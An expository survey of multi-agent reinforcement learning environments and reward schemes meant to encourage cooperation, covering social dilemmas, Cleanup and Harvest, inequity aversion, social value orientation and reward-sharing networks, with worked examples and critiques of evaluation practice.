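# Multi-agent reinforcement-learning environments that reward cooperation and relationship quality

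## Individual, collective and relational rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, such as a grid on a screen, a card game, or a conversation between language models. In most of this work, each agent learns to raise its own score. In a smaller body of work, an agent's score depends on what its whole group achieves or on how well it gets along with another agent. Researchers hope that such an agent will learn to cooperate, and will keep cooperating with partners and on problems it didn't encounter in training. This is hard to test, partly because "cooperative reward" can mean several different things.

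### From one agent to a Markov game

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes some or all of its environment's state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one run of the environment from start to finish, and the agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode. Training involves running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions that preceded high returns become more likely. The designer supplies only the reward and never marks an action as correct.

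Most methods also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. Discounting matters for cooperation because the harm from overusing a shared resource often arrives late.

The extension to several agents is the Markov game, of which *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives a compact statement. There are *n* players and a set of states. Each player has its own set of actions, and the next state depends (with some randomness) on the current state and on the joint action, meaning everybody's actions at that step. Each player *i* also has a reward function of its own, r_i, and tries to maximise its own expected return:

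$$R_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Here s_t is the state at step *t*, **a**_t is the joint action, and π is the policies of all players. Player *i*'s return therefore depends on policies that player *i* does not control. Its co-players, meaning both partners and opponents, are usually learning at the same time, so the environment keeps changing.

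The reward functions alone determine whether a game is cooperative, competitive or mixed-motive. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a game cooperative when all players share one reward, competitive when the rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive when each player has its own reward and interests partly overlap. It illustrates the last case with football. Players who care only about winning form a team in the strict sense. If each player also receives a bonus for every goal they score, a striker may shoot when a pass would serve the team better. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger bonus to the first player who scores an own goal, the player's interests conflict completely with the team's.

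### Social dilemmas

That last situation is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
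|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both defect, they get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator (4 beats 3), and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited by a defector (1 beats 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both, but either is enough for a social dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation is better for a player than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.

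A Markov game has no single action for cooperating. An agent moves, turns and picks things up, and whether it is cooperating depends on what it does over a thousand steps. The 2017 paper therefore treats cooperation as a property of whole policies. In its Gathering game, two players collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Firing earns no points, but it leaves more apples for the player who fires. The researchers matched peaceful and aggressive policies against each other, and the resulting table of returns was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

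*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes two common forms of dilemma that play out over time. In a public goods dilemma, somebody has to make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone enjoys. In a commons dilemma, the resource already exists and people are tempted to deplete it.

### A public goods game, worked through

Four players hold 10 coins each. Each decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. If player *i* contributes c_i, that player ends with

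$$r_i = 10 - c_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j$$

since 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4. Suppose for simplicity that everyone gives all or nothing.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

If all contribute, each gets 16. A player who then withdraws gets 22 and leaves the other three with 12 each. Withdrawing is the better choice in every row of the table, because each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 of a coin to that player. This is strategic free-riding, in which an agent benefits from others' contributions and withholds its own because withholding earns more. A better learner will only find this strategy sooner, since it does not depend on the agent being confused or weak. A lone volunteer cannot solve the problem, because contributors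 do better than they would in a group of pure free-riders only once there are three of them (12 against 10).

The numbers come from an experiment with people, reported in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Groups of four played this game online for ten rounds, in one condition with 10 coins each. Under the equal split, contributions fell over the rounds. When the experimenters instead paid each player 1.6 times that player's own contribution, the dilemma disappeared and contributions rose. The review *Deep mechanism design* describes the same contrast as a steep decline under the equal split and rapid learning of full contribution under individual payment.

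The incentive changes if one player's reward is the group's total instead of that player's own takings, even when the rules for the coins, including the equal split, stay the same. Contributing 10 coins then raises this player's reward from 58 to 64 if the other three contribute, and from 40 to 46 if none of them do. The gain is 6 in every case, so the player contributes regardless of what the others do, which is most of the theoretical case for collective rewards.

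When several agents act at once over a long episode, a single team reward does not show whose actions produced it. Working this out is called credit assignment. When learning fails at it, the result can be a lazy agent, which does little because its teammates' work brings in the reward anyway. A lazy agent looks like a strategic free-rider, but it would get more reward if it worked and has not learned this, whereas the free-rider has correctly learned that it does better by not working.

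### Four ways of scoring an agent

Write r_i for what the game pays player *i* and u_i for the reward that training uses. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a suite of twenty mixed-motive environments, keep these two layers apart and offer three ways of building the second from the first. Under own reward, the agent learns from its own payoff:

$$u_i = r_i$$

Under a team reward, every member receives the same signal, here the mean payoff:

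$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Using the sum in place of the mean changes the scale and not the best policy. Between the two lies weighted reward sharing, in which the agent keeps its own payoff and adds a fraction of each co-player's:

$$u_i = r_i + \sum_{j\neq i} D_{ij}\, r_j,\qquad 0\le D_{ij}\le 1$$

With every weight at 0 this is own reward, and with every weight at 1 it is the group total. In the public goods game, with one common weight, contributing pays once the weight passes one half. A simpler version, which Du and colleagues' review presents under the name of altruism, has a single dial *w* for mixing an agent's own reward with the group's mean:

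$$u_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar r$$

Separate weights let D_ij differ from one co-player to the next, and from D_ji, which a single weight cannot do. In Pant and Yu's model of the joint venture in which Sony and Samsung made LCD panels, Samsung's payoff has a weight of 0.86 in Sony's reward, while Sony's payoff has a weight of only 0.64 in Samsung's, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories than Samsung depended on Sony. Such a reward is relational because it depends on the agent's relationship with each co-player.

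A relational reward can also come from a judgement of how a relationship fared. Two language models in conversation may produce no payoffs that anyone could share out. A third language model then reads the dialogue and rates it. On the scale in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a project that trains language models on social role-play, the judge gives the relationship a value from −5 to 5: positive if the exchange improved it, negative if it deteriorated, 0 if nothing significant changed. One number for a whole conversation is thin guidance for learning. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, therefore have a language model estimate how much each utterance contributed, as a figure A between 0 and 1, and multiply this by the rating G for the whole episode. They do so for each dimension *d* on which the judge rates the dialogue, relationship being one, and rescale the scores within each dimension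 to the range from 0 to 1. The reward for utterance *t* is then a weighted average over the N dimensions:

$$r_{t,d}=G_d\cdot A_{t,d},\qquad u_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} w_d\,\tilde r_{t,d}$$

where the tilde marks the rescaled score and w_d is the weight of the dimension. This differs in kind from the earlier formulas, which do arithmetic on payoffs that the rules of a game fix. A judge's rating is an opinion, and training will favour whatever raises it, including things that have little to do with the relationship.

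### What training rewards and what evaluation measures

Researchers can evaluate agents on a different measure from the reward u_i that the agents learn from. For example, they can train four agents on own reward and report their collective return, the sum or average of all the agents' rewards over an episode, or train on a team reward and report each agent's individual return. Papers in this field do both, and a reader who misses the difference will misread the result. In the experiment with people, proportional repayment changed the payoffs of the game itself, rather than the training reward for the same game or the evaluation measure.

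Confusing training rewards with the game's payoffs can produce errors. If each of four players receives the group total of 64 as its training reward, adding up their rewards gives 256, four times what the game paid out. Evaluation measures should therefore use the original payoffs, as they do in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained "prosocial" versions of their agents on shared reward, but at test time they scored every version on the mean individual return of the agents under test.

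Pant and Yu raise the related concern that if a benchmark has only one reward, its ranking of learning algorithms may reflect that choice of reward more than the algorithms themselves. They trained sixteen algorithms on their environments under own, shared and team reward in turn and kept the payoffs the same, so a change in ranking would suggest an effect of the reward.

The choice of measure also matters. Du and colleagues list the sum of all rewards, the reward of the worst-off agent, and indices of inequality as possible measures. In the public goods game, one free-rider lowers the sum from 64 to 58, or about 9 per cent, but lowers the worst-off player's reward from 16 to 12, or 25 per cent. Reporting only the sum would make that group look nearly as cooperative as the one where everybody gives.

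### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer means that trained behaviour persists in situations not included in training. The word covers three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

To test how an agent copes with new co-players in a game it knows, researchers have to keep the map, rules and payoffs the same and replace only the other agents. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) do this in *Melting Pot 2.0*. Agents may train in the physical environment without limit, but they never encounter the test population during training and do not learn during the test. If the score drops, the unfamiliar co-players are the cause. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without such a test, researchers may mistake agents' growing fit to one another's habits for progress.

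A test on a new game should change the layout, rules or payoffs while the co-players stay the same, or at least behave in a known way. This is often impossible for agents in grid worlds. A Melting Pot policy, for example, cannot move from one game to another, because the observations and actions can differ. Tests therefore need games with a common interface, such as different kitchens in one cooking game, or games described in text. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game unchanged in theory, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of 12,000 pairings with prompts in five languages, found that it changes how often language models cooperate, and that the effect varies with the model and the language. A test on a new game therefore has to hold scale, language and wording fixed, because otherwise a change in behavior may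 only be a reaction to larger numbers.

Transfer to new partners and transfer to new environments are easy to confuse because they interact in training. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that self-play (training an agent alongside copies of itself) across many environments made agents better at working with new partners, although their training partners had hardly varied. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both. They train a population of partners across generated environments, then train a cooperator against that population, and test with held-out partners and held-out environments. When both change at once, a low score does not show which change caused it, so new partners must also be tested in old environments, and old partners in new ones.

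The boldest claim is that training transfers to a new kind of task, such as from payoff tables to moral questions or open conversation. Because the new task has so little in common with the training environment, the evidence depends on a careful comparison. The test needs the same starting model, the same prompts and grader before and after training, and preferably a control model given equal training on a reward unrelated to cooperation. Without the control, any change might come from the extra training alone. What transfers also depends on what the training taught. *GIFT* (2026) uses games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, to train language models for general abilities, but it steers their choices in matrix games towards the Nash equilibrium, the outcome from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is mutual defection. If anything carries over from those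 matrix games, it should be strategic reasoning rather than cooperation.

### Why a high collective return is weak evidence of a cooperative disposition

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a cooperative agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a teaching curriculum, describes the question as an ongoing area of research. A reasonable working definition is an agent that cooperates with those who reciprocate and does not let others exploit it, which is close to what Du and colleagues ask of agents among strangers. Collective return in training is weak evidence that an agent meets this definition.

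Agents may be peaceful only because their environment gives them nothing worth fighting over. In Gathering, agents trained where apples grew back quickly rarely fired their beams, while agents trained under scarcity fired often, even though all of them learned in the same way from their own reward.

Training partners may also never test how an agent responds to defection. In a group that has learned to cooperate, nobody defects, so an agent that always cooperates behaves the same as one that reciprocates. In two games from the 2021 Melting Pot experiments, prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well in training as their own-reward counterparts, then fell closer to random play in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them.

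Pant and Yu argue that two algorithms with equal returns may respond very differently to exploitation, and they propose auditing behaviour directly. The argument is sound, but their static audit does not yet demonstrate it, because it applied fixed actions to each environment instead of using the trained policies. Every algorithm therefore received the same exploitation count.

Language models provide better evidence that steady cooperation can hide different motives, though the models tested were not trained on a collective reward. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. When a game has a known last round, a purely self-interested player defects in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Expecting this, such a player also defects in the round before, and so on back to the start.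 Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round. The newest Google models cooperated until the final round and then always defected, so their record before that round would have looked like that of a committed cooperator.

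## Cleanup and Harvest: shared resources and rewards for fairness

Cleanup and Harvest are small grid games in which agents, usually five, collect apples worth 1 point each. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma and Harvest is a commons dilemma. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) set the standard form of both games, and over the next few years researchers tested many altered rewards on them. Several of these rewards raised collective return a great deal, but hardly any of the studies checked whether the agents had learned to cooperate with anyone except their training partners.

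### The rules of the two games

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares around itself. It can move, turn, or fire a beam at another agent. Firing the beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard at a rate that depends on how much waste is in a river some distance away. At each step, new waste has an even chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40 per cent of it. Apple growth slows as the waste builds up and then stops. Every episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can earn anything until one walks over and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent at the river is too far away to pick the resulting apples, so the agents who stayed in the orchard get them.

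In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so an area that agents have picked clean stays bare until the episode ends. At each step, an empty spot has a 0.5 per cent chance of a new apple if one apple is within two squares, 2 per cent if there are two, and 5 per cent if there are three or more. A new apple therefore takes an average of 200 steps to appear near one apple and 20 near three or more. Taking the last apple in an area immediately earns an agent 1 point but prevents any more from growing there. If the agent leaves the apple, another agent may take it.

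Both games are sequential social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues' term for games in which agents cooperate or defect through whole policies rather than single actions. An agent can clean a lot or a little, so researchers must choose a threshold above which a policy counts as cooperative. The games are also intertemporal, meaning that defecting always earns more over a short enough period and the damage shows only later.

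### Schelling diagrams

A two-by-two table of payoffs shows whether a two-player game is a dilemma, but a five-player game would need a table with five dimensions. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, needs only two curves. Its horizontal axis counts how many of the *other* players cooperate, and the curves give the remaining player's average payoff for cooperating and for defecting. R_c(k) and R_d(k) are the payoffs to a cooperator and a defector in a group with k cooperators in total. If ℓ others cooperate, the player chooses between R_c(ℓ+1) and R_d(ℓ).

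The two-player conditions for a social dilemma extend to groups. Universal cooperation must pay each player more than universal defection and more than cooperating alone, and fear or greed must be present:

$$\text{fear: } R_d(\ell)>R_c(\ell+1)\ \text{for small }\ell,\qquad \text{greed: } R_d(\ell)>R_c(\ell+1)\ \text{for large }\ell$$

Here is an invented example, a Cleanup for three agents.

| Others cleaning | Payoff for cleaning | Payoff for staying in the orchard |
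|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 |

If all three agents clean, each gets 40, more than the 0 each gets if nobody cleans or the 10 a lone cleaner gets. When the two others clean, an agent gets 70 by not cleaning and 40 by cleaning, so there is greed. When nobody else cleans, it gets 10 by cleaning and 0 by not cleaning, so there is no fear. Self-interested agents would settle on one cleaner, because that agent would drop from 10 to 0 by stopping and either of the others would drop from 50 to 30 by joining in. The group would then get 110 in total, compared with 130 if two agents cleaned. If a lone cleaner got −5 instead, perhaps because the others fined it, there would also be fear, and the group would settle on nobody cleaning.

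Nobody can calculate these curves for the real games, so Hughes and colleagues measured them by training agents with constrained behaviour. In Harvest, they made cooperators by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean. The payoffs in both games met the conditions.

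### Measuring how a group fares

The usual group measures come from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. For N agents with individual returns R_i over an episode of T steps, collective return and equality are

$$U=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

with U averaged over episodes. Many papers leave out the division by T and report the total. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the standard index of inequality in economics. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same. If one agent out of five takes everything, this formula gives 0.2, while some later papers divide by N − 1 in place of N so that the minimum is 0, which makes their figures hard to compare directly.

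Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. Agents that pick steadily for 1,000 steps score about 500, and agents that strip the map evenly over the first 200 steps score about 100. Perolat and colleagues also measure peace, which falls as agents spend more time out of the game after being hit.

### What agents do when they learn from their own return

Perolat and colleagues trained agents on the commons game from which Harvest derives. Its beam removes the target for 25 steps instead of fining it. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents on a larger map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, they moved at random and picked whatever apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. In the second, they became good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed. At the low point they collected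 fewer than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random, and none were left by about step 500 of an episode.

After roughly 1,500 episodes, collective return began to recover and eventually rose slightly above its early level. The agents had learned to shoot one another rather than to harvest with restraint. They did so first when apples were very scarce and later when they were fairly abundant, and because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were harvesting. When the researchers disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable. A Schelling diagram from late in training shows that shooting earned an agent more reward than holding fire whatever the others did, although the group would have collected most with seven of the twelve holding fire. In this game, continual conflict produced a healthy collective return and high sustainability, and only the peace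 measure revealed the conflict.

Inequality depended on the map. Where walls enclosed regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out of its region could take most of the apples for a long time. Without the walls, this advantage disappeared.

Greater capability can make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the game. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together, larger networks led to more joint hunting, because cooperation was harder to learn there. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games.

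### Guilt and envy

Since selfish agents do badly, an obvious remedy is to train every agent on collective return. Hughes and colleagues argue against this. It invites lazy agents, a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, and agents trained this way fit themselves to the outcomes of their particular co-players. They turned instead to inequity aversion, a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more:

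$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

Here e_i is a running total of agent *i*'s recent rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. This smoothing is necessary because two agents seldom eat an apple at the same step. The weights α and β set the strength of what the researchers loosely call envy and guilt, respectively. The values that worked best were α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, an agent 4 points behind each of its co-players loses 20 points of reward at that step, and an agent 4 points ahead of each loses 0.2.

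Guilt and envy were tested separately, and each worked mainly in one game. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt found solutions in which two cleaned consistently, and collective return rose well above the selfish baseline. Envy had no effect there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot, even when just one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined agents that over-harvested.

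Inequity aversion seems to work largely by solving a credit assignment problem over time. In Cleanup, the quickest way for an agent to get rid of guilt is to clean, which grows apples for the others. In Harvest, agents are penalized as soon as they over-harvest, hundreds of steps before the real harm occurs. Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the extra reward, and the benefit disappeared.

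Both solutions have drawbacks. Envious agents in Harvest lost many points to fines. Guilty agents succeeded in Cleanup only when guilt was widespread in the group, and Hughes and colleagues concede that such agents "are quite exploitable". These results come from groups that learned together, so guilty agents may also fit themselves to familiar co-players, which is the same problem Hughes and colleagues see in group rewards.

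### A reward for influencing others

Inequity aversion requires agents to observe one another's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this requirement and paid agents for changing what their co-players do. Agent *k* receives a weighted sum of its game reward and an influence reward:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\right]$$

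The first distribution gives the probabilities of co-player *j*'s actions given the action *k* took. The second averages those probabilities over all the actions *k* could have taken, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two distributions differ. Suppose *k* moves half the time, and *j* heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if *k* moves and 0.1 if *k* stands still. On average, *j* heads there with probability 0.5, so *k* receives a reward of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If *j* ignores *k*, the reward is 0.

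In one Cleanup run, an agent trained this way learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so co-players could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view. The final collective rewards were as follows.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (from the 2018 study) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, with access to co-players' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
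| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of co-players | 392 | 588 |

Every version outperforms training on own reward alone, but no single version beats inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues nonetheless present these results as an improvement on that method. Their figures also leave out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. This follows earlier practice, because such an agent leaves more apples for the others and so inflates the collective return.

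Influence is also not inherently cooperative, since chasing a co-player away changes its behaviour as surely as helping it does. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the outcome may depend on the environment. They argue that messages are safer, because a listener trained only on its own game reward will ignore messages that do not help it. That argument assumes repeated play, in which listeners can learn to ignore an agent that misleads them. Jaques and colleagues scored agents with their training partners, so it remains open whether an unfamiliar co-player could interpret an influencer's signals.

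### Social value orientation and mixed populations

In social psychology, social value orientation is a person's preference for how to divide rewards between self and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. If an agent earns r_i and its co-players earn r̄ on average, then

$$\theta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r}{r_i}\right),\qquad u_i=r_i-w\,\lvert\theta^{\mathrm{target}}-\theta\rvert$$

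An agent that earns 4 while the others average 1 observes an angle of 14°. Equal earnings give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while others earn something observes 90°. Each agent has a target angle and receives a penalty for missing it. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, and one with a target of 90° is altruistic.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. Some populations were uniform, while in others the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. The table gives mean collective return, with equality in brackets.

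| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Groups of uniformly altruistic agents earn a high collective return but share it very unequally. Most agents did the prosocial work and left the apples to a few who specialised in eating, and agents kept these roles whichever co-players they met. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy agent problem. Jaques and colleagues had earlier trained agents on a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards, with similar results. Collective return rose, but in every Cleanup solution that scored above 20, at least one agent earned zero or negative reward.

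McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and mixed populations had higher median returns in both games (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). This is limited evidence for diversity, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The mixed 75° group's excellent Cleanup result may therefore be due mostly to the angle rather than the mixture. At 45°, the only mean at which they trained both kinds of population, the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets was associated with higher median return when the mean was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

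They also describe the policies from mixed populations as more general. Those agents had met more varied groups in training, but they were evaluated only with co-players from their own training population. In a follow-up using other games, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with varied orientations, froze them, and trained a new agent against them on its own reward. They then tested the new agent with unfamiliar co-players from Melting Pot 2.0. Training against the varied agents helped in games with greed but no fear (Chicken) or fear but no greed (Stag Hunt), where the new agent learned to adjust to its co-players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it settled on one fixed policy and generalised poorly. The results support training with varied partners, but because the new agent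 had no social reward, they show little about whether an agent with social preferences copes with unfamiliar co-players.

### Did the designers write the answer into the reward?

The main objection to guilt and social value orientation is that an agent penalised for getting ahead will unsurprisingly share. This is partly unfair, since nobody programmed an envious agent to police the orchard or two guilty agents out of five to clean. But the designers did choose the formula, and they tuned its weights to the results. McKee and colleagues, for instance, used a different *w* for each game, choosing the value that gave altruists the highest collective return.

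Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to take the designer out of this step. Each agent gets its game reward plus the output of a reward network, a tiny neural network with two hidden units:

$$u_i=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i+\mathbf{b})$$

The input **f**_i lists the recent rewards of all five players, with the agent's own first. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and evolution sets the weights **W**, **v** and **b**. In each episode, five policies from a population of 50 play together and share one reward network from a separate population. The policies learn from the combined reward. Evolution selects policies by their individual game return, so a selfish policy can still spread. It selects reward networks by the return of the whole group, so a network that makes its users exploit one another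 does not spread.

With no reward network, the agents scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. With shared reward networks, they did about as well as inequity-averse agents. In Cleanup, it was roughly enough for agents to find it rewarding when others were rewarded. Harvest needed a network with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps so that agents would also react when others took too much. Wang and colleagues take this difference as an argument for evolving rewards, because a designer could not have anticipated the right weights for every environment.

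Evolution set the weights, but the researchers still chose the inputs, which again include every agent's rewards, and chose group return as the measure for selecting reward networks. The controls show that the choice of group return mattered. When each agent had its own network, evolved on its own return, and met random partners, the agents did no better in Cleanup than with no network. Individual networks worked only when the researchers also matched cooperators with cooperators. Evolution found a form for the social reward, but it produced altruism only when selection already favoured groups. The co-players again came from the training population. The best weights also differed by game, so a network evolved for Cleanup may not suit Harvest.

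### Combining altruism with fairness

These four altered rewards date from 2018 to 2020. The reference line of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* places it at a 2022 conference, and the paper compares its own reward with inequity aversion. It addresses the problem of the altruists who share unequally. For two agents, it replaces the return in the learning update with

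$$U=\left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where α is the weight on the agent's own return. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary reward sharing, and as ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value. In Cleanup the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Under plain sharing with α = 0.3, an agent would much rather earn 10 while its partner earns 90 (worth 66) than have both earn 50 (worth 50). With ρ = 0.2 the lopsided outcome is worth only about 51, so the agent has almost no reason left to sacrifice itself. If it takes the 90 and leaves its partner 10, the result is worth about 22.

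The main Cleanup test had two agents and a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine runs out of ten with the combined reward and in two with inequity aversion. With own reward or a team reward, one agent always did the cleaning while the other benefited without helping. The pair earned about 310 points per episode with the combined reward, against 180 with the team reward, 140 with inequity aversion and 120 with own reward. When the beam worked reliably, the combined reward led both agents to clean in only six runs out of ten, so some of its advantage depends on the task being hard for one cleaner. The combined reward also came first in Harvest, but that comparison used only one random seed.

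The researchers tuned α and ρ separately for each game, so the objection about writing in the answer also applies here. The agents also never played with co-players from outside their training. Testing them with such co-players would be interesting because the agents rarely punish free-riders, so a partner that stopped cleaning might well keep collecting apples at their expense.

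## Reward-sharing networks: agents with a stake in one another's return

The fairness rewards in Cleanup and Harvest treat all of an agent's co-players alike. In a reward-sharing network, an agent can have a large stake in one co-player's return and none in another's, so the designer chooses who has a reason to help whom. Agents may neglect or attack co-players in whom they have no stake.

### The weight matrix

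The separate weights of weighted reward sharing form a table with one row and one column for each agent, which now also includes each agent's weight on itself. The entry in row *i* and column *j*, written w_ij, is the reward agent *i* gets for each point agent *j* earns:

$$u_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad\text{for example}\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, agent 1 gets a point for each point that it or agent 2 earns, and nothing for agent 3's points. Agent 2 has a stake in agent 3, and agent 3 has a stake in agent 1. Each row shows whom an agent has reason to help, and each column shows who has reason to help that agent.

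Some papers write the matrix the other way round. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the entry in row *i* and column *j* as the share of its own reward that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. Each row adds up to 1 because agents redistribute the game's rewards without adding to them.

### How large a stake makes cooperation pay

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and suppose an agent receives (1−w) of its own payoff and *w* of the other player's. Its training reward is then:

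| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 4w |
| **Defect** | 4(1−w) | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 4(1−w), which means w > 1/4. If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 4w > 1, which also means w > 1/4. The threshold is the same in both cases because cooperating always costs the agent 1 point and gives the other player 3. The agent's reward includes (1−w) of the cost and *w* of the benefit, so it gains by cooperating when 3w > 1−w. For any cost *c* and benefit *b*, the threshold is c/(b+c).

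Willis and colleagues express the same result as a self-interest level of 3/4, the largest share of their own payoffs that both players can keep and still resolve the dilemma. In their examples of Chicken and Stag Hunt, the level is 2/3.

An agent above the threshold, such as one with w = 0.3, cooperates whatever the other player does, so a player with no stake in it can exploit it by always defecting. Cooperating with such a player gives the agent a training reward of 1.2, more than the 1 it would get by defecting, but its game payoff is 0 and the defector's is 4.

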